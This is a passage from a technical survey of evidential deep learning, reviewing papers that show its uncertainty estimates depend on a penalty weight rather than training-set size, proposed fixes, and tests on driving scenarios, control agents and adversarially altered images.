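A direct test of the split is to train the same kind of model on more and more examples from the same source. By the definitions of the two uncertainties, the epistemic estimate should shrink towards zero, and the aleatory estimate should settle at the true noise level. Bayesian counting passed this test in the coin example.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues credit the formal version of the test to Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), who set two requirements for a second-order distribution. The distribution should become less uncertain as the sample grows, and it should narrow to a single point with unlimited data. Both requirements apply to inputs like those in the training set. For example, a model trained only on dry roads should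 remain highly uncertain about a snow-covered road, however large its training set.

### Ten tosses and ten thousand give the same loss

Suppose a network sees one kind of frame whose labels behave like tosses of a coin. It outputs a beta distribution with mean p, and the two parameters add up to S. If a share q of the training labels are heads, the expected squared error for heads, averaged over the training set, is

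q(1 − q) + (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/(S + 1)

The network can't change the first term, and it can bring the second to zero by predicting p = q. The third term falls as S rises, so the loss is lowest when S is as large as possible. With p and q both at 0.7, the average loss is 0.226 for S = 12, 0.212 for S = 102 and 0.210 for S = 10,002. The number of tosses doesn't appear in the formula, so these figures are the same for 7 heads in 10 tosses and 7,000 heads in 10,000. A Bayesian would set S to 12 after ten tosses, but the network can keep lowering its loss by raising S to 10,002 and beyond.

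The same thing happens with other losses. The average loss over several candidate probabilities can't be lower than the loss of the best candidate, so a network can put all its weight on that candidate without increasing its loss. Jürgens and colleagues prove that for any convex loss without a penalty, and a sufficiently flexible network, one of the best solutions puts all its weight on a single point for every training input. An earlier proof by Bengs and colleagues covered only Dirichlet distributions, while this one also covers real numbers and counts.

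To see whether training finds this solution, Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks, each from different starting weights, on the same 1,000 examples for up to 15,000 passes. Without a penalty, the two beta parameters were still growing when training ended, so the "evidence" rose with the length of training even though the data stayed the same.

Some methods use another loss, which averages the candidate probabilities and scores only the average. Like Hayta and colleagues' simplified loss, it leaves the total count undetermined. In the simulations, networks trained this way had very different parameters from run to run.

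### A penalty weight in place of a count

A penalty for evidence stops the collapse to a point, and *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, by Shen, Ryu and colleagues, works out where it stops. The paper proves that several evidential methods with different names and motivations, including posterior networks and a later version of prior networks, minimise equivalent losses. With a logarithmic loss and a KL penalty of weight λ on the whole distribution, the best possible output is

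α_k = 1 + η_k/λ

where η_k is the true probability of class k. The formula contains the penalty weight but not the sample size. For a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, it gives the following results.

| Penalty weight λ | Best output | Vacuity | Aleatory estimate (expected entropy) | Epistemic estimate (mutual information) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1.7, 1.3) | 0.667 | 0.545 | 0.140 |
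| 0.1 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.167 | 0.597 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | Beta(71, 31) | 0.020 | 0.609 | 0.005 |
| 0.0001 | Beta(7001, 3001) | 0.0002 | 0.611 | 0.00005 |

The second row is exactly the Bayesian answer after 7 heads in 10 tosses, and the last row is the answer after 7,000 heads in 10,000. So 1/λ acts as the number of tosses, which the designer chooses before seeing any data. With λ = 0.1, the best output is Beta(8, 4) whether the training set holds a thousand tosses or a million. The aleatory estimate should be 0.611, the entropy of the coin, in every row, but it also depends on λ, although much less than the epistemic estimate does.

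The estimated evidence doesn't depend on the sample size because the evidential loss adds a penalty for every example, so the total penalty grows as fast as the data. Bayes' rule uses the prior only once for the whole dataset, so the prior matters less as data accumulate. For a single coin tossed N times, setting λ to 1/N would restore the Bayesian answer. This wouldn't work for a camera network, because its training set contains many kinds of frame. With 10,000 frames and λ = 1/10,000, the output that minimizes the loss has evidence of 10,000 both for a common kind of frame and for one that appears three times.

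The formula doesn't apply exactly to Sensoy and colleagues' 2018 classifier. Shen and colleagues show that a squared-error loss also leads to a fixed target, though it has no simple formula. They also write the 2018 penalty as if it applied to the whole distribution, but Sensoy and colleagues reset the correct class's parameter before applying it, so the evidence for a label that never varies has no upper limit. For ambiguous frames, though, the original loss has the same problem, as the foggy-frame example showed.

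Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as a budget. The designer chooses the penalty's weight, which determines the sum of the epistemic uncertainties over all training examples. Training then divides this sum among the examples, and some may get more than others.

All of this assumes unlimited data and a network that can fit any function. A real network trained on 500 images meets neither condition, so its evidence could still respond to more data. Shen and colleagues checked this by training evidential classifiers on samples of increasing size and measuring mutual information, the epistemic estimate, on a fixed test set. Accuracy rose with the sample size, but the epistemic estimate stayed almost constant. In a separate experiment, the aleatory estimate changed when they changed λ, as in the table.

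### A claimed error in the earlier proofs

Bengs and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2022, but Shen and colleagues say two of the 2022 proofs are wrong. In the disputed theorems, Bengs and colleagues state that if the penalty is too strong, the distribution doesn't narrow to a point even with unlimited data, and that if it is too weak, the uncertainty doesn't fall steadily as data accumulate. According to Shen and colleagues, both proofs set the differential entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point to 0 instead of minus infinity.

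The difference matters because the penalty in these theorems grows as entropy falls. A uniform distribution of width w has a differential entropy of ln w, which is 0 when w = 1, about −4.6 when w = 0.01, and falls without limit as w approaches 0. Any positive penalty, however weak, therefore becomes infinite when the distribution concentrates completely.

With this correction, Shen and colleagues conclude that the theorem about weak penalties no longer holds. The theorem about strong penalties holds in a stronger form, since the distribution now does not narrow to a point at any positive weight. The value of minus infinity is standard, so the correction looks sound to that extent. Evidential learning is no better off, because the stronger theorem means that no choice of penalty can satisfy the second requirement.

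In 2023, Bengs and colleagues made the broader argument that virtually no proper scoring rule exists for second-order distributions. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. Squared error is proper for ordinary probabilities, so we can train a weather forecaster using only records of whether it rained. Shen and colleagues answer that the argument covers losses that compare a second-order distribution with observed labels, but not losses that compare it with another second-order distribution. Losses of the second kind could avoid the problem, provided someone can supply the other distribution.

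### What the network should have reported

Jürgens and colleagues propose a reference distribution for epistemic uncertainty. It is the distribution of predictions for one input that would result from drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source and training an ordinary network on each. Its spread measures how much the prediction depends on which training set was drawn. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, for example, the observed share of heads has a standard deviation of 0.145 after 10 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000. Jürgens and colleagues don't claim that the reference distribution is the one true measure of epistemic uncertainty, since it also depends on the type of network and how it is trained.

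Drawing new training sets repeatedly is impractical with real data, so they tested the idea in a simulation. Each input was a single number between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of a positive label varied between 0.5 and 0.9. They used samples of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples and retrained an ordinary network 100 times at each size to approximate the reference distribution. They then trained evidential networks with the same hidden layers and compared the results with that reference.

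Without a penalty, the loss that averages over candidates gave a distribution that was far too narrow. A penalty with a weight of 0.01 widened it, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially for inputs between 0.5 and 1, where there was no training data. Varying the weight from 0.001 to 0.5 made little difference. A badly chosen weight therefore does not fully explain the mismatch, because a single weight raises or lowers the uncertainty everywhere, while the reference distribution is narrow in one region and wide in another.

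### Several splits, one fit

The NIG regression used in evidential critics has a different problem, which Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) describe in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*. The data-fitting part of the loss depends only on the Student-t distribution that the NIG distribution produces. The network outputs four numbers, but the Student-t distribution has fewer parameters, so different outputs can fit the data equally well.

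The delivery robot predicts how many minutes a trip will take. Suppose α = 3 and β(1 + ν)/ν = 4, and the predicted mean is the same in every row.

| ν | β | Aleatory variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.364 | 0.18 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 99 | 3.96 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 2 |

All four rows give the same Student-t distribution for trip times, with 6 degrees of freedom and a squared scale of 4/3, so no number of recorded trips can show which row is right. But the robot should act differently depending on which row is right. If it is the first, the robot should record more trips, because they would remove about nine tenths of its uncertainty, but if it is the last, more trips would be almost useless.

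The epistemic share of the total variance is 1/(1 + ν), so the split depends entirely on ν, which the fit does not determine. This is a problem for a designer who wants the robot to stop only when it lacks training data, though it does not matter for a critic that uses only the total variance, such as the one by Akgül and colleagues.

Amini and colleagues' penalty, |y − m|(2ν + α), breaks the tie in the same direction however much data there is. With α fixed, a smaller ν always gives a lower penalty. The full loss therefore falls as we move up the table, until nearly all the uncertainty counts as epistemic, even if the robot has recorded a million trips and only the traffic varies.

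### How the regression estimate works anyway

Despite this, evidential regression often gives higher epistemic uncertainty where training data are missing. To find out why, Meinert and colleagues tracked 50 networks through training on the noisy cubic curve that Amini and colleagues had used.

They found that ν depends on how quickly the network learns each part of the curve. The penalty lowers ν in proportion to the prediction error, which is largest in the first few passes. ν stays relatively high where the network fits the curve quickly, because the penalty's effect soon weakens, and falls further where the network fits it slowly. Once the fit is good, the errors are small and ν moves towards zero so slowly that training usually ends long before it gets there. The epistemic estimate therefore mostly reflects how fast the network learned. Slow learning can resemble a lack of data, because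 networks often fit sparse regions late, but a complicated stretch of road with thousands of examples may also take a long time to learn.

The noise had a standard deviation of 3 at every point on the curve, but the usual formula's aleatory estimate peaked at about 0.7. The width of the fitted Student-t distribution came close to 3, so Meinert and colleagues suggest using that width as the aleatory estimate and 1/√ν as the epistemic one. For the robot's trips, the width would be 1.15 minutes in every row of the table, so the data do determine it. But 1/√ν would range from 3.2 in the first row to 0.1 in the last, so the new definition does not solve the epistemic half of the problem.

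In another test, the noise varied while the density of the data stayed constant. The noise variance was a hundred times higher on the right half of the input range than on the left, with a narrow spike between the two. Under the original penalty, the epistemic estimate on the right included some of the extra noise. A modified loss that measured each error relative to the predicted noise made the epistemic estimate roughly symmetric. The modified loss therefore separated epistemic from aleatory uncertainty better, though the test used only a simple curve with 1,000 points.

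The results on photographs were less encouraging. Meinert and colleagues repeated a test in which a network estimates the distance to every point in an indoor scene, using over 27,000 training pairs. The original epistemic estimate was nearly the same as the width of the Student-t distribution, which they regard as aleatory. Their own epistemic measure, 1/√ν, was less helpful for finding errors. They also trained an ordinary network that predicts only a mean and a standard deviation. As training went on, its standard deviation became less well calibrated but better at distinguishing unfamiliar images. Evidential regression can therefore detect unfamiliar images well without separating the two uncertainties.

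### When a ranking is enough

The critics mostly accept that evidential methods are useful. To detect unfamiliar images, a network only has to give them higher uncertainty than familiar ones, so it doesn't matter whether the evidence for a familiar image is 10 or 10,000. Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains why evidential methods do well on such tasks. Meinert and colleagues add that the exact uncertainty value matters less if the system hands the decision to a person when uncertainty is high.

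Shen and colleagues compare evidential classifiers with energy-based detectors, which are ordinary classifiers trained so that the sum of their exponentiated outputs is high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. An evidential classifier's total evidence distinguishes these inputs in almost the same way. The researchers trained evidential classifiers on CIFAR-10 with penalty weights (λ) from 0.1 down to 0.0001 and tested how well each detected images from four other datasets. Detection was generally best with the smallest weights. By their formula, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 raises the target evidence for a familiar image from 10 to 10,000, even though the training images stay the same. A designer who tunes λ for detection will therefore tend to choose an evidence scale that is unrelated to the number of training images.

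A ranking may be enough for a robot to pick out the strangest of today's frames, but the robot's owner can't use it to decide whether to keep collecting data, because a tenth of the frames will always rank in the top tenth, even after a million more examples. If a designer instead sets a stopping threshold at a vacuity of 0.05 and later retrains the network with a different λ, the same frames may fall on the other side of it. The ranking can also be wrong, as when the 2018 classifier gave ambiguous digits from its own training set about the same epistemic uncertainty as pictures of clothing.

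### Early stopping and a change of name

Some recent work keeps the evidential loss and tries to make it good enough in practice. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) model clicks on search results as depending on whether the user looks at a position in the list and whether the item there is attractive, with a beta distribution for each probability. They show that the model's training objective also favours concentrating each distribution on one point. They adopt Meinert and colleagues' view that evidential learning is a useful heuristic, and describe two ways to prevent this collapse, rewarding entropy and stopping training early.

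They simulated 100,000 searches with known probabilities so they could check the estimates. For the five positions in the list, their best training method gave distributions concentrated around the true values. Separate runs settled on somewhat different values, but their distributions mostly overlapped. These results are decent support for a usable proxy at one sample size, but weaker support for the proxy responding correctly to more data, because the designer chooses both the entropy weight and the stopping time. In the simulations by Jürgens and colleagues, longer training on the same examples increased the estimated evidence.

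*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* accepts that the estimate doesn't vanish with unlimited data, and interprets vacuity as distributional uncertainty, Malinin and Gales's third kind. It leaves out uncertainty about the network's weights because an evidential network keeps only one setting of them, whereas a full Bayesian treatment would consider many. The paper also proves that mutual information approaches (K − 1)/(2S) as the total S grows. For the coin with λ = 0.01, this gives 1/204, or 0.005, as in the table. So although vacuity and mutual information ranked two of the robot's frames in opposite orders, they shrink at the same rate when evidence is plentiful.

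The new name doesn't help a designer who needs to know whether more training data would reduce the uncertainty, because both measures depend on S, which the penalty still controls. Changes to the activation function don't address this either. Pandey and colleagues call their work on vanishing learning signals "orthogonal" to research on the reliability of evidential uncertainty.

### Methods that put the sample size back

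Posterior networks have an obvious advantage here, because they multiply a probability density by a number N. In the 2020 design, N is the number of training examples. If the density around a familiar frame stays the same while the training set grows tenfold, the evidence also grows tenfold. (This wouldn't happen with a budget N that the designer sets in advance.)

Training can undo part of this advantage. The density is computed on the encoder's compressed version of the image, and the encoder can change the scale of that representation. If it halves all distances in six dimensions, every density rises by a factor of 64 without any new examples. The loss still favors the same target evidence, so training may push the encoder towards whatever scale produces it. Shen and colleagues also found that density models may perform poorly even with a moderate number of dimensions, and saw no clear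 advantage from them on real images.

Yoon and Kim ran the accumulation test on their flexible version of EDL. They increased the training set from 500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in seven steps and averaged the model's epistemic uncertainty over a fixed test set. The average fell at every step. In the same test, the 2018 method and DAEDL, which uses density, showed no consistent trend.

This is the best result for a single evidential network trained directly on labels, but some of the steady decline in epistemic uncertainty could come from better accuracy rather than more evidence. Yoon and Kim measure epistemic uncertainty as a variance, which depends on the predicted probabilities as well as the amount of evidence. Suppose the total S stays at 100 while a two-class model improves and its typical top probability rises from 0.6 to 0.95. The summed variance then falls from 0.0048 to 0.0009,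 with no increase in evidence. A test on frames whose labels are inherently ambiguous would avoid this problem, because the right probabilities stay the same however much data the network sees. Yoon and Kim say that their method still relies on external regularisation to control epistemic uncertainty.

Shen and colleagues think the basic mistake is ignoring uncertainty about the network itself, and they propose a more thorough fix. Their method, Bootstrap Distillation, trains several ordinary networks on different random subsets of the data, then trains one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This spread is a practical substitute for the reference distribution and provides a training target that labels alone can't. It should shrink as data accumulate.

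In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the epistemic estimate fell with more data. The method was also the best or close to the best at detecting unfamiliar images and finding misclassified ones, with the clearest gains on CIFAR-100. Training takes longer because it involves several networks, but the finished model still needs only one pass per image, which is the main attraction of evidential learning for a robot. They leave for future work a full proof that the uncertainty vanishes.

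Bootstrap Distillation answers the objection about accumulating data better than the other repairs do. It is weaker on unfamiliar inputs, where it relies on the networks' predictions differing. If every subset contains only dry roads, all the networks may make the same wrong prediction about snow, and the evidential network will learn to copy that shared prediction.

### Varying the data and the noise separately

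It is not enough for an epistemic estimate to fall with more data, because it may also rise with the noise. A robot will then treat a hard-to-predict scene as an unfamiliar one. A full benchmark would train the same method on, say, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 examples, each at three levels of label noise. The epistemic estimate should change mainly with the number of examples, and the aleatory estimate mainly with the noise level.

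None of the experiments above varies both the amount of data and the noise. Shen and colleagues and Yoon and Kim vary the amount of data, while Meinert and colleagues' test with the spike varies the noise. On a physical robot, Shithil and Liu found that their critic's epistemic estimate fell as they trained it on 20, 100 and 200 failure trajectories, but they too varied only the amount of data. Combining these results doesn't replace the grid, because they come from different methods and tasks.

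Research outside evidential learning shows why both estimates should be checked as the amount of data changes. *Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses a network with a distribution over its weights to estimate both uncertainties across a loaded structure. Epistemic uncertainty rose when there were fewer training samples, as it should. The model's eight learned noise variances barely changed once each experiment had more than 500 samples, but the overall aleatory estimate across the structure still fell as the training set grew.

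Some of this movement is harmless, since the coin's aleatory estimate also moved under exact Bayesian counting. It is a problem if the estimate keeps drifting once data are plentiful, or if it changes with a penalty weight the designer sets. Evidential classifiers' estimates have changed with the penalty weight in experiments, and the standard regression formula missed the true noise by a wide margin on a curve with 1,000 training points.

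## Which perception errors raise the uncertainty estimate

An epistemic uncertainty estimate that falls as relevant training data accumulate is useful to a car only if it is also high when the car's perception of the scene is wrong. Whether it is high depends on what caused the error.

### Four ways to misread a stopped van

Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second towards a van stopped in its lane. A camera network turns each frame into a simple map of the vehicles ahead, and the policy uses the map to decide whether to brake.

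The van may be unfamiliar because it carries scaffolding that hides its outline, and the training set contained nothing like it. Training on a few hundred such vans would remove the uncertainty, so an ideal epistemic estimate would be high. An ideal aleatory estimate would be low, because the view is clear and a network trained on such vans would identify it confidently. In practice, a network without relevant data has little basis for an aleatory estimate.

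The van may also be familiar but ambiguous. In fog it looks like a grey rectangle, and the training set contains thousands of grey rectangles, half of them vans and half overhead road signs. Ideally, the aleatory estimate is then high and the epistemic estimate is low.

The camera network may also miss the van completely, perhaps because its white doors look like the bright road behind it. The policy then receives a map of an empty road, similar to thousands of maps it has handled correctly. For a critic that receives only this map, the ideal estimates of epistemic and aleatory uncertainty are both low.

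Finally, someone may have altered the input to cause an error, for instance with a sticker whose pattern makes the network wrongly detect open road. Training on enough altered images could correct the error, so the uncertainty is epistemic by the definitions used here, and an ideal estimate would be high whenever the alteration succeeds. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) argue that it would be better for the network to keep recognising the object correctly than to give a high uncertainty estimate, because the alterations they study mean nothing to a person.

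| The stopped van | Ideal epistemic estimate | Ideal aleatory estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar load, clear view | High | Low |
| Familiar grey shape in fog | Low | High |
| Missed, so the map shows an empty road | Low | Low |
| Altered to look like open road | High, unless the network still recognises the van | Low |

### What an empty map cannot show

Even an ideal critic would give low uncertainty estimates for the missed van. Suppose it had trained on 10,000 maps that showed an empty road, and a vehicle was actually there in 2 of those cases. It would assign a 0.02 per cent chance of a hidden vehicle to every such map, with plenty of data to support that figure. The estimate would be the same for the 2 wrong maps as for the 9,998 correct ones, so any threshold low enough to stop the car for the missed van would also stop it on every empty road.

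The camera image still contains the van, so the camera network could in principle output little evidence for an empty road. But this helps only if the network's uncertainty is passed on to the policy. If the network passes on only its most likely map, an unfamiliar, ambiguous or altered van can also appear there as an empty road, and the critic then receives no more information than if the network had missed the van with full confidence.

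A sequence of observations may reveal an error that can't be detected from a single observation. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tests eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly, using an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. One detector uses several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and its score is the smallest squared error among a set of sampled predictions. Applied to a driving agent's maps of its surroundings, this detector would give a high score if a van 60 metres ahead in one map were missing from the next, because no prediction would fit. The score would stay low if the camera network had never detected the van, since each empty map would be consistent with the one before.

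Several detectors identified perturbed observations with high accuracy. Delayed observations remained difficult to detect, even when Mittag and colleagues compared the scores with those of undisturbed runs at the same time steps. This is understandable, since a delayed observation shows a real state the agent was in a moment earlier. In the driving example, a half-second delay would show the van 10 metres further away than it is, in an otherwise normal map. None of the eight detectors is evidential, but a method that uses one observation at a time would have even less information about a delay.

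### The 2022 comparison of four methods

In their 2022 study of uncertainty in reinforcement learning, Charpentier and colleagues mainly tested unfamiliar inputs. They set four requirements for an agent's uncertainty estimates:

- As the agent trains in an environment, its epistemic uncertainty about that environment should fall.
- An agent that explores by sampling from its epistemic distribution should need less experience than one that samples from its aleatory distribution.
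- After training, epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very different from the training environment.
- After training, sampling from the epistemic distribution should earn more reward in changed environments than sampling from the aleatory distribution.

To sample from the epistemic distribution, the agent draws one plausible *average* reward for each action and takes the action with the highest draw. When it samples from the aleatory distribution, it instead draws one possible *outcome* for each action. Charpentier and colleagues also used the ordinary strategy of taking the action with the highest predicted reward and occasionally acting at random.

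The study added four uncertainty methods to a deep Q-network. Dropout ran the network 80 times with random parts disabled, and the ensemble consisted of 80 separately trained networks. For both, the variance between the predictions is the epistemic estimate, and the average predicted noise is the aleatory estimate. Deep kernel learning converts the state into 64 numbers and compares them with 80 learned reference points for each action. Its uncertainty grows with distance from those points, and it doesn't separate epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. The evidential method was a posterior network, which derives its evidence from the density of the training data.

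The three tasks were small, with states of four numbers in CartPole, six in Acrobot, and eight in LunarLander, the spacecraft task. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and gets a reward of 1 for each step, up to 200. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-part arm up to a given height and gets a reward of −1 per step. Charpentier and colleagues trained every agent with five random seeds, saved 20 versions of it during training, and tested each version over 10 episodes.

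| Requirement | Dropout | Ensemble | Deep kernel learning | Posterior network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic estimate falls during training | No | No | No | Yes |
| Epistemic sampling learns faster than aleatory sampling | Yes | Yes | Has only one estimate | Yes |
| Epistemic estimate detects pure noise | Poorly | Poorly | Very well | Very well |
| Epistemic sampling earns more after training | Yes | Yes | Has only one estimate | Yes |

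With the ordinary exploration strategy, all four methods learned at a similar speed, but only the posterior network's epistemic uncertainty fell. The other estimates rose or did not settle. This is a point in favour of density-based evidence. However, Charpentier and colleagues rescaled each method's uncertainty to between 0 and 1, so the curves show the direction of change but not whether the size of the estimate was sensible at any stage.

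The results for sampling are weaker evidence that the split is correct than they seem. Suppose two actions have average rewards of 10 and 9, each action's rewards have a standard deviation of 5, and the agent knows both averages to within 0.1. With normal distributions, aleatory sampling picks the worse action about 44 per cent of the time, however much the agent learns, while epistemic sampling almost never does. An agent would therefore do better with epistemic sampling even if both uncertainty estimates were quite inaccurate, provided the aleatory one was larger.

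The aleatory estimate may have been wrong in CartPole and Acrobot. The standard versions of both tasks have deterministic physics, so a correct estimate should become small once the policy settles, and sampling from it should do little harm. But agents that sampled from it got low and unstable rewards during training. The estimate may have reflected changes in the network's own learning targets.

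### Noise is an easy outlier

For the detection test, Charpentier and colleagues replaced every reading with random noise from a standard normal distribution, regardless of the agent's actions. Deep kernel learning and posterior networks detected the noise very reliably. This agrees with the theory, since both methods provably become uncertain as a state moves infinitely far from the training data.

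In CartPole, though, an episode ends when the pole leans more than 15 degrees, or about 0.26 radians. The standard version records the angle in radians, and about 79 per cent of noise readings exceed that limit in one direction or the other. A simple check on the angle would catch these without any estimate of uncertainty. A similar check would not catch the missed van, because every value in the resulting map is normal.

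The tests with perturbed states come closer to an ordinary sensor fault. They multiplied the readings by 1 + x, where x was a random number centred on 0 and its spread depended on the perturbation strength. Every method earned less reward as the perturbation grew stronger, but epistemic sampling still earned more than aleatory sampling. Deep kernel learning and posterior networks consistently assigned higher epistemic uncertainty to perturbed states. Perturbed actions were the hardest case, and none of the four methods has a theoretical guarantee for them.

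Charpentier and colleagues also recorded videos of the posterior-network agent in LunarLander. At a perturbation strength of 0.5, the spacecraft avoided crashing, and the agent's uncertainty rose as the spacecraft moved away from the landing zone. At a strength of 2.0, the agent's uncertainty was much higher, especially as the spacecraft approached the ground, and the spacecraft crashed.

These tests can't show whether the estimate responded to the wrong readings themselves. Multiplying a lean of 2 degrees by 1.5 gives 3 degrees, an ordinary reading in CartPole. If the agent then pushes too hard, the cart soon reaches an unusual state, where a high epistemic estimate is correct even if the sensors are working. An average over whole episodes combines the moment of the mistake with its consequences. For a car, it matters a great deal whether the estimate rises when the van disappears from the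 map or only after the car has started to skid.

### From eight numbers to a photograph

A density over four to eight numbers is fairly easy to learn, but a photograph contains thousands or millions of numbers. The results also may not carry over to other evidential networks. In Sensoy and colleagues' classifier and Amini and colleagues' regression, evidence comes directly from the last layer and doesn't necessarily fall as an input moves away from the training data.

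Nobody seems to have repeated the four-way comparison on control tasks with camera images. Mittag and colleagues cite a 2021 benchmark by Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro that perturbs observations in visual environments, but their own experiment uses LunarLander again.

The closest evidence comes from image classification. *probly* compares methods on ImageNet by how well their epistemic estimates distinguish familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones, averaged over three runs. Deep ensembles clearly outperformed a single ordinary network, while the 2018 evidential method and posterior networks were among the worst. This reverses the 2022 ranking on control tasks, where ensembles did poorly and posterior networks did very well.

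The two evaluations differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of their different results. One tests the detection of noise in the inputs of a deep Q-network, and the other tests the detection of real photographs with an image classifier. Unfamiliar objects on a road are much more like the photographs than the noise, so the success of posterior networks in CartPole is less relevant to choosing a method for a camera than the photograph result.

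### A new class or a mixture of known ones

If the camera network reports high epistemic uncertainty, what this means is an open question, according to Cerutti and colleagues. The input might belong to a new class, and they mention work by Bao and others (2021) that uses evidential learning to recognise actions in videos when the test set also contains unknown actions. But the uncertainty might also come from ambiguity between known classes. Their example is a classifier for cats, dogs and wolves, where it could be useful for the classifier to report that "this input is either a dog or a wolf, but not a cat."

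Vacuity alone can't show whether an object belongs to a new class, since it depends only on how much evidence the classifier outputs. It may be high for a new kind of vehicle, but also for an ordinary van in snow or for a foggy shape whose evidence the training penalty has suppressed. It may also be low for a new class. For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may output plenty of evidence for "dog" when shown a wolf, because the wolf looks so much like a dog.

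Gao and colleagues count the similarity between a 0 and a 6 as a source of aleatory uncertainty. They also measure conflicting evidence, which they call dissonance, but they say it doesn't correspond directly to either aleatory or epistemic uncertainty and can contain elements of both.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Composite Classification Uncertainty*, offer a direct answer to the dog-or-wolf problem. Their network can assign evidence to a set of classes as well as to a single class. If annotators can't tell whether a blurry animal is a husky or a wolf, they label it with both, and the network learns from that label. For K classes, the belief in a set A and the vacuity are

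b_A = e_A / T, u = K / T

where T is K plus all the evidence, for single classes and sets alike. The total belief assigned to sets of two or more classes is called vagueness. Li and colleagues work through two outputs for three classes, which become the survey's example if we call the classes cat, dog and wolf.

| Evidence | Probabilities of cat, dog, wolf | Vacuity | Dissonance | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
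| 3 for cat, 24 for "dog or wolf" | 0.13, 0.43, 0.43 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 for cat, 12 for dog, 12 for wolf | 0.13, 0.43, 0.43 | 0.1 | 0.744 | 0 |

The probabilities and the vacuity are the same in both rows, so you couldn't tell the rows apart from an ordinary evidential classifier's main outputs. In the first row, the network has learned from animals that people could identify only as "dog or wolf". In the second, it has learned from clearly labelled dogs and wolves that resemble the animal being classified. An unfamiliar animal would ideally produce little evidence of any kind, with a vacuity near 1 and no vagueness.

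On four image datasets, Li and colleagues report better results than five competing methods. Their network needs training labels that contain sets, but most datasets don't have such labels. Their version also requires that the sets don't overlap, so a driving system could have "pedestrian or cyclist" or "pedestrian or post" as a set, but not both.

Vagueness alone also doesn't show whether uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic. The blurry image would have a vagueness of 0.8 in either case. The uncertainty is aleatory if the image contains nothing that distinguishes a husky from a wolf. It is epistemic if an expert could have identified the animal from the same image, because better labels would then remove the uncertainty.

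Some of these distinctions don't affect a car's immediate decision. If the network has narrowed the object ahead to a van or a lorry, the car has enough information to brake. It doesn't if the object could be a van or an overhead sign, because the car should stop for the van but drive under the sign. If the network outputs only its total uncertainty, the policy can't distinguish these two cases.

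### Inputs altered to deceive

An adversarial example is an image with a small, carefully chosen change that a person would hardly notice but that can make a network misclassify it. Kopetzki and colleagues tested whether four models that output Dirichlet distributions would at least become uncertain about such images. The models were the 2018 evidential classifier, a prior network, a posterior network, and a network trained to reproduce the predictions of an ensemble, much like Bootstrap Distillation.

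Their program searched for changes that increased the classification error, within a limit on the total change called the radius. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.5 allows an average change of about 0.009 per value. They then used the area under the precision-recall curve to score how well each model's uncertainty, measured by differential entropy, separated altered photographs from the originals. With equal numbers of altered and original photographs, guessing scores 50 and the lowest possible score is about 31.

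| Model | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential classifier (2018) | 48.4 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| Prior network | 53.3 | 55.6 | 49.2 | 35.4 |
| Posterior network | 63.4 | 42.1 | 32.9 | 31.2 |
| Ensemble distillation | 55.8 | 57.3 | 38.7 | 31.4 |

For all four models, the score was lower at the largest radius than at the smallest, even though larger changes should be easier to detect. At a radius of 4, the posterior network's score was close to the minimum, so the network was *less* uncertain about nearly all the altered photographs than about the originals. In one example, a model correctly classified a photograph of a frog, then classified altered versions as a deer or a bird with at least as much evidence.

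The way Dirichlet distributions represent evidence may partly explain this. In the 2018 classifier, each class has a parameter of at least 1, so the probability of the correct class can't fall below 1/S, where S is the sum of the parameters. To reduce that probability to 0.001, a change to the input must raise S to at least 1,000 by creating evidence for other classes. With ten classes, the vacuity is then at most 0.01. Searching only for the change that makes the answer most wrong therefore also produces a low uncertainty estimate.

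Some results were better. On a small dataset of motor measurements, the posterior network's detection score reached 99.0 at the largest radius, probably because density is easier to estimate there. Posterior networks and ensemble distillation were also better at detecting changes produced by a simpler search. So these estimates can give some protection against crude tampering or large faults in simple sensors.

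Kopetzki and colleagues also altered images to change the uncertainty itself. In the driving example, this could make an unfamiliar vehicle look familiar, or make an ordinary road look so strange that the car stops. They used CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and pictures of house numbers as the foreign one. The 2018 classifier scored 80.3 at telling the two sets apart on unaltered images. At a radius of 0.5, the score fell to 34.6 when they altered the foreign pictures and to 21.7 when they altered the familiar ones. Guessing would score about 28, given the sizes of the standard test sets.

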